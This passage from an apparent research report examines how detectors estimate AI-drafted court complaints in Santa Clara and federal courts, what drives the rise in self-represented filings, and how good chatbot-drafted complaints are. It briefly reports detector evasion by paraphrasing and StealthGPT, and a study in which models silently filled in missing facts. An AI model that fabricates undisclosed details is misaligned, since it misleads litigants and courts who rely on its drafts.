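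Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on old filings. Courts have plenty of these from the same kind of litigants, and any flag on a complaint from 2019 is almost certainly a mistake. The true positive rate is harder to estimate because the estimate depends on filings with invented citations, which are an unusual sample of AI-assisted writing.

### Do careless filers resemble everyone else?

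A filing gets into the database because its author did not check the citations, and probably did not check much else. Someone who reads the draft closely and rewrites half of it is less likely to be in the sample and less likely to be flagged by the detector. The measured true positive rate may therefore be too high for ordinary complaints, which would make the estimated prevalence too low. If 40% of complaints are flagged and the false positive rate is 2%, the estimated prevalence is 43% if the detector catches 90% of AI-assisted complaints, but 66% if it catches 60%.

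Visokay and colleagues found a similar problem. The open Pangram model did unusually well on some of their test texts because they resembled its training data. Without those texts, its measured true positive rate on AI-generated English fell from about 90% to 73%, and keeping them would have understated prevalence by roughly 20%. The Stanford researchers call their own estimates conservative, which is consistent with an error in this direction. The age of their sample could also lead to an underestimate, since many of the known AI filings must come from models that people used in 2023, 2024 or 2025, and a 2026 model may write differently. The researchers told KQED that detection will get harder as developers train models to imitate human style.

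Some filings may also be wrongly labeled as AI-written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, but it also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. In other cases, a person may have taken a list of cases from a chatbot and written the rest unaided. Mistakes like these push the estimate up, but a few would have little effect. If one in twenty of the "AI" filings were really human, the 43% in the example would come out at about 45%.

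Invented citations appear mainly in motions and briefs, so the known AI texts probably include few complaints. A detector trained on these texts could learn to recognize AI writing in legal argument but miss it in a plain statement of facts about a leaking pipe. Well-chosen controls can reveal this kind of mismatch, but they can't replace the AI-written complaints missing from the sample.

#### Amateur style

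The known AI texts may also come disproportionately from people without lawyers. Cronkite News (2025) reported that in October 2025 self-represented litigants accounted for 189 of the 324 American cases in the database and lawyers for 128. If most of the known human filings were by lawyers, a detector could partly learn to separate lawyers' writing from everyone else's. It would then flag self-represented litigants who had never used a chatbot.

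Amateur style can't account for most of the 72% figure for self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara in 2026. A detector that simply reacted to amateur prose would have given a high figure in 2024 too, but the figure that year was 19%. Even if no self-represented plaintiff used AI in 2024 and the whole 19% consisted of false positives, the correction formula gives (72 − 19) ÷ (100 − 19), or 65%, for 2026. This check is rough because it treats the published shares as raw counts of flagged complaints and assumes that people's unaided writing did not change in two years.

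The estimate that about a third of lawyers' complaints were AI-assisted is less certain. If the method is based mostly on AI writing from self-represented people, it may miss much of the AI writing in complaints that a lawyer has polished. If it detects only 60 of every 100 AI-assisted complaints by lawyers, the real share would be about 55%, and the gap between lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs would be much smaller than it looks.

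Using the same error rates for lawyers and self-represented people can give a good countywide estimate but still distort the comparison between the two groups. Researchers could test for this directly by running the detector on each group's complaints from before ChatGPT and comparing how often it wrongly flags them. They could compare true positives the same way, using the filings with invented citations. The near-zero countywide result for 2022 is weak evidence on whether error rates differ between the groups, because the method already treats filings from before ChatGPT as human-written.

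### Editing, translation and templates

The tenant might write three pages herself and ask a chatbot only to correct the grammar. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found that AI writing shifts a text's measurable style in a consistent direction, but AI editing does not. Some words were still far more common in AI-edited text than in human text, including "notably" (27 times as frequent) and "consequently" (about 21 times). But people also use these words without AI, so one "consequently" is not enough to show that a complaint was AI-edited.

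Detectors disagree widely about texts that people and AI wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on essays and scientific texts of this kind, in which current AI models had typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. The open Pangram model flagged 94.2% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. A researcher counting every kind of AI assistance would get very different results from the two, even if neither produced any false positives.

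A detector that measures how much of a text AI changed could in principle let researchers separate complaints that a chatbot drafted from those it only tidied up. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then multiplies the share of the text that AI edited by how heavily AI edited that share. It also reports the two quantities separately, because completely rewriting one paragraph in ten could produce the same combined score as lightly editing every paragraph. The combined score rises after further AI editing, falls when a person revises AI text, and stays nearly the same when one person edits another's work.

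Translation is harder to classify. If the tenant wrote her account in Vietnamese and had a chatbot translate it into English, the chatbot would have chosen nearly every English word, though the facts and demands were hers. It would be correct to count her complaint as AI-assisted, but misleading to use it as evidence that a chatbot had thought up her lawsuit.

Shared templates cause errors in clusters. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on webpages tended to come from the same sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to a site's standard text. A law firm that files 200 complaints from one template could produce 200 false positives or none. If a lawyer used AI once, to write the template, the detector might correctly flag all 200. Leaving out debt collection cases removes the largest source of such copies, but landlords' lawyers and personal injury firms use templates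 too.

A template that a firm or court wrote before ChatGPT barely distorts the estimate, because older filings also contain it and the calibration accounts for it. Standard wording introduced in 2024 or 2025 is a bigger problem, because the method will count it as growth in AI use if it resembles AI prose.

### The Georgetown critique

The most detailed objection to using detectors in court research is Georgetown Law's response to Shah and Levy's federal study, *Pro Se Automation*, which ran Pangram on a sample of 1,600 complaints. The response, which predates the Stanford study, calls Pangram a proprietary black box and says the federal study supports its accuracy with a single working paper that had not tested it on legal text. Detectors that do well on one subject often do worse on another. They flag non-native English speakers too often, miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, and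 have trouble with documents that mix human and machine writing. The response concludes that repeating the method in state courts would misidentify who is filing and why.

*Pro Se Automation*, the federal study, offers some evidence that Pangram seldom mistakes human-written complaints for AI text, since the detector flagged essentially none of the complaints from before AI tools. Visokay and colleagues got a similar result on web pages from before 2022, where the commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100. The open Pangram model flagged 1,593 of the same pages. Because the two models have very different error rates despite coming from the same developer, a claim about Pangram's accuracy means little without the version and settings.

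These tests show that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI, but they do not show how much AI text it misses in court filings. The Stanford researchers' trouble with it suggests that it may miss a lot. The criticisms about paraphrasing and mixed documents also concern missed AI text. Georgetown Law cites a test in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram much harder to fool, with few misses even on AI passages rewritten by StealthGPT, a tool designed to evade detectors. Missed AI text makes the count too low, so these criticisms give little support to the view that researchers are exaggerating the use of AI in court.

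#### Non-native writers

The concern about non-native speakers is more serious, because detectors may wrongly flag their writing as AI-generated. It goes back to a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. According to Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), all seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. Help from AI made the essays look more human to these detectors, so a student who used a chatbot could have been less likely to be flagged than one who didn't. Schnell cautions that the results concern the models and detectors of 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

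Calibrating a detector on complaints filed before ChatGPT partly corrects a countywide estimate for false positives on non-native speakers' writing, because those filings include their complaints too. The correction is too small if their share of plaintiffs has since grown, perhaps because chatbots made it easier for them to sue. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 2% of native speakers' complaints and 20% of non-native speakers'. If non-native speakers went from 10% to 30% of those who write without AI, the overall false positive rate would rise from 3.8% to 7.4%. If the detector flagged 40% of all complaints and caught 90% of those written with AI, a researcher using the old rate would estimate that 42% were written with AI, instead of 39%. That error is small for the county, but the detector would still wrongly flag one in five of the non-native speakers who wrote unaided.

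### Why a flag is not proof against one filer

At the middle setting in the table, the detector flags 90% of AI texts and 15% of human ones. If a third of 1,000 complaints are AI-assisted, it flags 300 of those 333 and 100 of the other 667. The correction formula recovers the correct number of AI-assisted complaints, but it can't identify the 100 flagged plaintiffs who wrote theirs unaided. A judge who accused all 400 would be wrong about one in four. If only 5% of the complaints were AI-assisted, about three in four flags would be wrong.

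Even a very high detector score doesn't prove that a complaint was written with AI. Schnell points out that a reader could take "98% AI-generated" to mean the probability that AI generated the text, the probability that the writer used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. *SurfacePrint* (2026) presents a detector developed with funding from a Canadian project to protect courts from AI-generated content. It warns that users should expect false positives and never rely on the detector alone in high-stakes decisions.

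Some people have relied on detectors anyway. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it, according to Visokay and colleagues. The story's author denies using AI. In a Texas voter fraud case, Justice Department attorneys ran defense filings through Pangram and complained of "defense by ChatGPT", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. Some of those filings already disclosed the use of AI, and one of the two defense lawyers said they used it under time pressure after the other had a medical emergency. The Pangram results therefore probably added little, and a judge can assess the quality of the arguments without them by reading the filings and checking the citations.

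## Is AI bringing more people without lawyers to court?

The Stanford study measured how people write complaints, not how many they file. The AI-assisted share of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara could have risen from 19% to 72% without any increase in lawsuits. Finding out whether more people are suing without lawyers requires counting cases by whether the parties have lawyers, and the best such counts come from the federal courts.

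Shah and Levy (2026), two doctoral students, used those counts to follow more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal 2005. Their paper, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, also titled *Pro Se Automation*, is the federal study that ran the detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints. They left out prisoners' suits, which follow different rules. They also left out mass litigation, because one episode in northern Florida produced 196,000 self-represented filings in a single year.

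### Federal filings since ChatGPT

In fiscal 2025, federal courts received 79% more self-represented cases than in an average year before AI. The self-represented share of all cases had been fairly steady for two decades before it began to climb in fiscal 2024.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Represented cases (estimate) | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
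| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | About 11% | 193,000 | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 213,000 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 186,000 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 206,000 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | 18.0% |

Federal fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2023 began shortly before ChatGPT's release. The last column uses calendar years. The estimates of represented cases are calculated from the totals and shares that Shah and Levy report.

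Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. People suing without a lawyer brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022, and 39,167 in fiscal 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The difference matters because only plaintiffs choose to be in court. *The New Pro Se* reports a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% since.

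The detector results show that AI writing has reached federal complaints, but not who is using it. Shah and Levy sampled 200 complaints a year, so the 18.0% for early 2026 is 36 complaints, and the true figure could plausibly be from 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints filed with and without lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes all 1,600 as filings by people without lawyers. The sample probably contains too few self-represented filings, because it comes from a public archive of documents that attorneys, journalists and researchers happened to open.

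### New plaintiffs or former clients?

Shah and Levy divide the people behind extra self-represented cases into "entrants", who would otherwise not have sued, and "switchers", who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. They explain both with a model adapted from the economist Gary Becker, who studied how households choose between making something themselves and buying it.

In the model, a person with a possible claim compares three options. Not suing is worth nothing. Hiring a lawyer is worth the expected recovery minus the lawyer's fee. Suing alone is worth a smaller expected recovery minus the cost of the person's own effort. Someone who does sue will hire a lawyer if:

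lawyer's fee ≤ (expected recovery with a lawyer − expected recovery alone) + cost of own effort

The right-hand side is what having a lawyer is worth to that person. AI reduces the effort of representing oneself and may improve the result, so this value falls while the lawyer's fee stays the same.

Take the tenant with her $16,000 claim, and a neighbor with a $60,000 claim against the same landlord. In this invented example, AI makes suing alone worth $5,000 more to each of them:

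| | With a lawyer | Alone, without AI | Alone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | $12,000 − $16,000 = −$4,000 | $6,000 − $7,000 = −$1,000 | $7,000 − $3,000 = $4,000 |
| Neighbor | $40,000 − $20,000 = $20,000 | $25,000 − $7,000 = $18,000 | $26,000 − $3,000 = $23,000 |

AI leads the tenant to sue when her best option would otherwise be to do nothing, so the court has one more case. The neighbor would have sued either way but now does so without a lawyer, so the number of self-represented cases rises by one while the total number of cases stays the same. AI changes the decision only for people whose best options were already close in value. Someone who would come out $50,000 ahead by hiring a lawyer, after paying the fee, would still hire one.

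Shah and Levy find that represented cases stayed essentially flat, so people switching from lawyers to self-representation cannot alone account for the rise in self-represented cases. If all 18,280 additional self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 had come from switchers and nothing else had changed, represented cases would have fallen by about 9%. Instead they were about 7% above their long-run average. Switching could explain the whole rise only if lawyers had found new cases to replace every one they lost.

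But the flat count doesn't show that switching is rare. By the estimates in the table, represented cases fell by about 27,000 in fiscal 2024 and rose by about 20,000 the next year. Both changes are larger than the whole increase in self-represented cases, so several thousand people could have dropped their lawyers without noticeably changing the total. Lawyers also use AI, and may be offsetting lost clients by taking on claims they would once have turned down. A better test would be to count represented cases separately in civil rights, consumer credit and other areas where people often sue alone, because a loss of clients should be easiest to see there.

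Some plaintiffs fit neither label well. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. None would take the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. In the model he is an entrant, although he had wanted a lawyer. Other people may have learned that they had a claim only from a chatbot, an effect that isn't separated out in Shah and Levy's model. Some of the extra cases come from people who already sued without lawyers and now do so more often, but a preliminary analysis by last name suggests that this effect is small compared with that of new filers.

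### The courts' workload

Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days of filing in fiscal 2023 to 2025 as before the pandemic, although there were far more cases. If AI helped people only with the complaint and the new cases then failed, that share would have risen, because courts would have closed those cases quickly. To avoid making recent cases look faster than they were, Shah and Levy counted only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended.

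Each self-represented case also generates more docket entries, which are lines in the case's official record, such as a motion, a response, an order or a hearing date. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case had risen 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases had risen about 87% (1.87 × 1.38 ≈ 2.58). These figures cover the 54 of 94 federal districts with complete docket data. Most of the growth is recent, so the average increase since late 2022 is only 64%.

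Entries in represented cases also rose, by 23% per case, from 18.2 to 22.5. This increase was smaller than the one in self-represented cases, but it applies to many more cases. If the per-case figures held nationwide for a full year, about 200,000 represented cases would generate about 860,000 more entries than before, and self-represented cases about 570,000 more. This gives some support to Georgetown Law's complaint that the study blames court strain on people without lawyers. But docket counts don't measure judges' time, and a self-represented case may need more of it per entry because federal judges must read such filings generously and often have to explain procedure.

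Shah and Levy also compared how self-represented cases ended, among those that finished within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The combined share of losses and dismissals fell only slightly, from 79% before to 76% since. Georgetown Law points to the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as possible signs of improvement, but judges also dismissed a slightly larger share than before, and a dismissal is usually bad for a plaintiff too.

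The number of self-represented cases ending within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000, and dismissals among them rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If the original 2,000 cases would still have been dismissed at the earlier rate of 60%, about 1,300 of the 2,000 additional cases were dismissed, or 65%. The additional cases would then be only a little weaker than the original ones. If most of them were worthless, their dismissal rate should have been much higher. Cases that last longer than 180 days could still turn out differently.

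### Is AI the cause?

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no control group of similar people without AI and can only compare recent years with earlier ones. They say they have not identified a causal effect, but that the pattern is hard to explain without AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that no one has been able to show that AI is driving litigation "that otherwise would not have come to court".

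#### Timing

Georgetown Law objects that self-represented filings began to rise in 2021, well before ChatGPT. That early rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. A second federal database tracks individual cases and gives somewhat higher shares. In it, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in fiscal 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, then returned to 14.1% in 2022. It passed the 2019 level only after that, reaching 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025.

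Fiscal 2023 fits the AI explanation less well. Self-represented cases were already about 4,000 above their long-run average, but represented cases were up too, so the self-represented share had not risen. Whatever raised filings that year probably affected people with lawyers as well. The detector found AI text in only 1.0% of complaints from 2023, though that count misses people who only asked a chatbot for advice. The increases in 2024 and 2025 are easier to attribute to AI because they came as AI text was spreading and mainly involved people without lawyers.

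#### Hard times and weaker enforcement

Hardship may also push people into court without lawyers. Tashea notes that self-represented federal filings rose nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law uses Shah and Levy's own data to report a much larger increase of 42% from 2008 to 2012, with the share rising from 10% to 14%. Either increase means that the long-run average of 11% hides some real change. In all four of California's federal districts, the pre-AI count peaked between 2010 and 2012.

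Household debt reached $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025, and more borrowers were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Georgetown Law argues that these borrowers get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But the number of self-represented defendants fell, when this argument would predict a rise. Hardship may instead have led more people to sue, for example a lender or a former employer, but nobody has shown that it nearly doubled the number of self-represented plaintiffs in three years.

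Georgetown Law's other explanation is that the federal government stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost an estimated 70% of its attorneys. Individuals may have brought some of those claims themselves, which could have contributed to the fiscal 2025 increase, the largest by number of cases. But the federal pullback can't explain the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration. The self-represented share rose by 3.1 percentage points that year, more than in fiscal 2025.

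#### Place and type of case

In all but six states, self-represented filings were higher in fiscal 2025 than in any pre-AI year, so a local cause, such as one court's new self-help program, is very unlikely. But this pattern doesn't distinguish AI from a recession or a change in federal policy, which would also affect the whole country.

Comparing types of case could be more revealing, because AI should help most where the main work is writing down what happened. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" by how often people represented themselves in them before AI. The simple types included civil rights, foreclosure and employment, and the complex types included patents, insurance and product liability. The self-represented share rose sharply in simple cases but barely changed in complex ones.

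Much of this contrast follows from how cases were divided into simple and complex. If the number of self-represented litigants doubled everywhere, a type of case with a 30% self-represented share would gain far more percentage points than one with a 3% share. The docket figures suggest that something like this happened. Self-represented entries per court rose 179% in simple cases and 82% in complex ones, while entries per case rose 48% and about 1%. Dividing entries per court by entries per case gives the number of self-represented cases per court, which grew by about 88% for simple cases and 80% for complex ones. The rise in entries per simple case is therefore better evidence of an AI effect than the rise in the number of simple cases.

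#### Vermont

Some of the growth in complex cases comes from immigration suits, and Vermont is the extreme example. Its federal court received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked a judge to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Applicants had been sharing instructions online, including a Reddit guide to getting a first draft from Microsoft Copilot and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it.

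This is the clearest case of AI helping people sue, but AI was only one of several causes. The applicants also had long delays to complain about, a guide to follow, cheap help from a lawyer, and a small court known for moving quickly. Some of them would probably have sued in another state if the guides hadn't recommended Vermont. The national trend doesn't depend on these applicants, because without Vermont the self-represented share in fiscal 2024 would have been 16.6% instead of 17.1%.

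In other districts, self-represented filings fell, even though people there had the same chatbots. Filings were 66% below their pre-AI peak in western Louisiana and 58% below it in southern Illinois. Most years look low compared with a single peak year, and those peaks may have been unusual. Still, local conditions can clearly outweigh any increase from AI.

AI probably accounts for a good part of the federal increase since fiscal 2024. It fits the timing and the concentration among plaintiffs better than the other explanations do. The size of its share is unknown.

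### State courts

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which have simpler rules and typically charge about half the federal filing fee of $405. The fee argument doesn't apply to California, where the tenant would pay $370. Easier access could also make the effect smaller, because someone who could already use small claims court or fill in a template has less to gain from a chatbot than someone who has to write a federal complaint.

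State courts received 11.3 million civil cases in 2022 and 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract cases drove the increase. In the 28 states with complete figures, they rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it can't have caused the 21% rise. Contract cases rose another 11% in 2024, according to the State Justice Institute, a nonprofit that funds improvements in state courts.

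Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), told Law360 in 2025 that nothing in the economy seemed to explain the growth in contract cases, which left AI as a possible cause. She added that courts didn't know whether it was. NCSC had no data on whether the people filing had used AI or had lawyers.

Debt collection is a simpler explanation for most of the growth. Debt lawsuits rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, and in many places passed their pre-pandemic level, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). GBH News (2026) reported that in Massachusetts they rose more than 60% in two years, to 146,000 in 2025, and that nine companies filed over three-quarters of them.

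Preliminary figures for 2025 fit this explanation. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that, in the states and territories that provided figures, contract cases rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025, and small claims from 671,000 to nearly a million. Suits by sellers and creditors grew fastest, from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000, while injury and property cases grew only modestly. Courts' clearance rates, which compare cases closed with cases received, have started to fall after several years of improvement.

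The companies filing these suits may well be using AI to produce them. But ten thousand complaints from a bank would not show that people like the tenant are going to court more often. Their cases could have doubled without changing totals this large by much.

#### California and the Bay Area

California didn't supply a 2025 breakdown by case type, but courts in Southern California report similar growth. The superior courts of Los Angeles and Orange counties received more civil suits in 2025 than in any year since 2016, partly because of debt collectors, according to Legal Newsline's account of a study by the legal data company Lex Machina. David Slayton, who runs the Los Angeles court's administration, told the National Center that it was reasonable to suspect AI but that the court couldn't "definitively attribute" the increase to it.

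The Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026) covers ten years of filings in the state's trial courts, including those in Santa Clara and San Francisco. The detailed figures divide cases by county and type, according to the council's *Research and data*, but they stop at fiscal 2024–25, so they don't cover 2026. State law also requires the council to report each year on filings, staffing, backlogs, case timelines and workload. The council's summary of that requirement doesn't mention whether the parties had lawyers.

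No one appears to have published a count of self-represented civil filings for Santa Clara, San Francisco or California as a whole, so the claim that AI has brought more people without lawyers to the Bay Area's superior courts is unproven. Total filings aren't enough to test it. If a court received 20,000 civil cases a year, 1,000 of them from self-represented plaintiffs, and that number doubled, the total would rise by only 5%. An ordinary change in the number of debt collection cases could hide that increase or produce one of the same size.

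The nearest local count comes from the federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes both counties. By Shah and Levy's figures, that court had about 840 self-represented cases in fiscal 2025, compared with 685 in 2012, the highest year before AI. That 23% increase is consistent with the national trend, but few disputes like the tenant's can go to federal court. Unless her claim rested on federal law, she and her landlord would have to be from different states, with more than $75,000 at stake.

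## Are complaints drafted with AI better, and do they succeed more often?

AI-assisted complaints are probably easier to read than most complaints that self-represented litigants write alone, but there is no good evidence that they succeed more often. In the most detailed study, which covers federal cases, judges dismissed complaints with signs of AI use somewhat more often than others.

A complaint can be clear and still fail. At least six things determine how good the tenant's complaint is:

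| Quality | In the tenant's complaint |
|---|---|
| Readable | A judge can follow what happened with the pipe and the deposit |
| Complete on the facts | She mentions the lease, the rent she paid and the dates |
| Legally sufficient | Her facts cover every element of breach of contract, so a demurrer fails |
| Accurate in its law | Any statutes and cases she cites exist and support her point |
| Realistic | She asks for $16,000, not $160,000 |
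| Successful | She wins, or the landlord pays her a reasonable settlement |

A chatbot can write readable sentences about almost anything, but it can't supply the date of a leak that a tenant forgot to mention or make her landlord's promises easier to prove.

### What judges notice

In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, Kim (2026) interviewed Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who reads many filings by people without lawyers. Some are handwritten and take a while to decipher. Braswell gets through motions drafted with AI faster than those that litigants wrote themselves. She has to watch for errors and invented cases, but she generally understands the arguments better, which she thinks makes her a little more able to help. In person, litigants who used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence now answer confidently, having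 rehearsed with a chatbot.

Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, has also seen "better pleadings" and better-informed responses to motions to dismiss, which are the federal counterpart of a demurrer. But one response that at first seemed to make sense cited cases that don't exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

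Both judges are comparing AI-assisted papers with what laypeople write unaided, which is a low standard. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a survey in which federal judges and court clerks described self-represented litigants' papers as hard to read, with important facts missing or buried in a long story. It also describes a pre-ChatGPT experiment in which laypeople and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts on a mock court website. The laypeople were worse at reporting legally important details. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written which claim, rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, though some laypeople did well and some lawyers did poorly.

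Judges can only assess the AI use they notice. Braswell recognizes it by the prose and sometimes by invented cases, so she may mistake a carefully edited AI draft for a litigant's own good writing. That would make AI look less helpful to her than it is.

AI also makes it easy to write too much. Donald Sauve of Minnesota sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge for $275,000 in a handwritten complaint, which the court dismissed within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he used ChatGPT and Claude to help him file a neatly typed complaint with 50 further documents, according to TechSpot's summary of a New York Times report, though better presentation doesn't give a court jurisdiction. James Tyminski, an Ohio defense lawyer, told Law360 about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently written with AI. The court struck most of them and then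 dismissed her case, though he thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. His firm represents the other side, but he had little to gain from admitting that her claim was viable.

### Does the complaint contain the right facts?

Murphy, in *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, tested how well five OpenAI models turn a layperson's story into a complaint. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, the chat version of GPT-5, and GPT-5.1. The test had five steps:

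1. Murphy, at Harvard Law School, chose three kinds of claim under Massachusetts law: a tenant whose landlord interferes with her use of her home, a parent who wants a custody order changed, and an injured person suing for negligence.
2. GPT-5.1 wrote ten short stories for each, in the style of someone without legal training.
3. Murphy combined each story with ten sets of names, places and sums of money, which made 300 cases.
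4. Each of the five models drafted a complaint for every case, for a total of 1,500.
5. GPT-5 mini graded complaints on whether they stated facts for every element of the claim, and whether real cases supported the points for which the models cited them.

Murphy had GPT-5 mini check for the elements of the claim only in the 300 complaints it had written itself, and all 300 passed. Besides the self-grading, the result is less impressive than it sounds because the stories already contained every fact the claim needed, so the model only had to repeat them. Murphy also writes that the complaints were far better than anything a person could produce without a lawyer, but the test included no complaints written by people.

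The tenant is likely to leave things out. She might describe the leak in two paragraphs without saying when it happened, although the deadline for suing over her furniture depends on that date. A good lawyer would ask her for it. Lou and Shin call this part of the job "lawyering", as opposed to legal reasoning, which is applying the law to a question that someone has already stated clearly. They argue that the standard tests of legal AI measure only legal reasoning, because experts have selected and arranged the facts beforehand. The scores therefore show how well a model can do for a lawyer, not for someone who doesn't know which facts matter.

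*AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a test in which sixteen law professors answered 40 clear questions on contract law, then graded a mixture of their colleagues' answers and AI answers without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. So the tenant could probably get a good answer to a clear question about her lease. But someone had already framed the questions in the test, and she may not know which question to ask.

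The evidence on incomplete stories is less encouraging, though it is older and mostly not about law. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 experiment in which, 41.1% of the time, models filled in missing details without saying so and answered. In another, training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. Lou and Shin also ran a small experiment on multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exams. All three models they tested did worse when they altered the questions to resemble how people without lawyers write.

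They conclude that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because a lawyer can supply the clear facts a model needs. This could happen, but it isn't inevitable. A model that asked the tenant when the leak began would help her more than it would help a lawyer, who would have included the date anyway.

A useful test for her situation would therefore start from an incomplete story and let the model ask questions. *LexPilot* (2026) does this for civil disputes under Chinese law, with ten models that include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Another AI model plays the client and is given the history and key facts of the case. It answers only what the tested model asks, and expresses uncertainty when it doesn't have the information. Real clients are harder because they also misremember, change the subject and leave out facts that make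 them look bad.

Comparisons with lawyers' drafts have tested earlier models. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored consumer complaints written by AI models and human experts. Claude 3 and the experts did best, and the evaluators often praised the experts' "strategic framing" and "attention to detail". The paper also cites a 2024 study in which GPT models' complaints about cryptocurrency investments were nearly as convincing as lawyers' but shorter and less detailed. Today's models may have closed these gaps. The tenant can't get a lawyer, so the relevant comparison for her is between a chatbot's draft and her own.

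### Is the law right?

Murphy asked the models to cite relevant case law and looked up each case in CourtListener, a free public database. Even GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, made up 5.6% of the cases it cited, and the worst model made up more than 30%. The true rates may be slightly lower, because a real case missing from the database would count as invented.

The models also misused real cases. By GPT-5 mini's grading, fewer than half of the real cases each model cited supported the point they were cited for. GPT-5.1's citations failed 50% to 78% of the time, depending on the type of claim. Murphy calls the support figures "suspiciously low" and checked some of the results by hand. Some of the errors were real. For example, one complaint asked the court to change a custody order and cited a decision in which the judges had expressly declined to consider such a change. In another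 instance, the grader was too strict and rejected a relevant decision because its list of factors did not exactly match the one in the complaint. The true error rate is therefore probably lower than Murphy's figures, though nobody knows by how much.

AI grading is a general problem for this kind of test. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese-law test that includes drafting complaints, compared the scores given by several candidate AI graders with those given by human experts. It uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview as its grader because that model did well overall, although another model agreed more closely with the experts on drafting.

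The tenant can avoid most of this risk by telling the chatbot not to cite cases, since a complaint seldom needs them. Murphy notes that people without lawyers often ask for unnecessary citations and other "legalese".

Leaving out the citations won't fix a bad legal theory. Dan Ho, the co-author of the Stanford study, worries that even without inventing cases, AI may produce arguments that nobody should rely on, according to Focal News. The tenant's complaint might, for example, claim that a landlord automatically owes three times the deposit whenever he returns it late. A reader can look up a suspicious case name in a minute, but she would need to know some landlord-tenant law to doubt that claim. Ho also thinks AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have hardly any access to legal knowledge. With AI, the tenant might state the facts more clearly but use a worse legal theory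 than she would have on her own.

### Is the demand realistic?

Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim that people without lawyers often get bad advice from ChatGPT about what their case is worth. In settlement talks, a plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store demanded $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, and the plaintiff mumbled, "Well …" She explained the law and suggested a lower amount.

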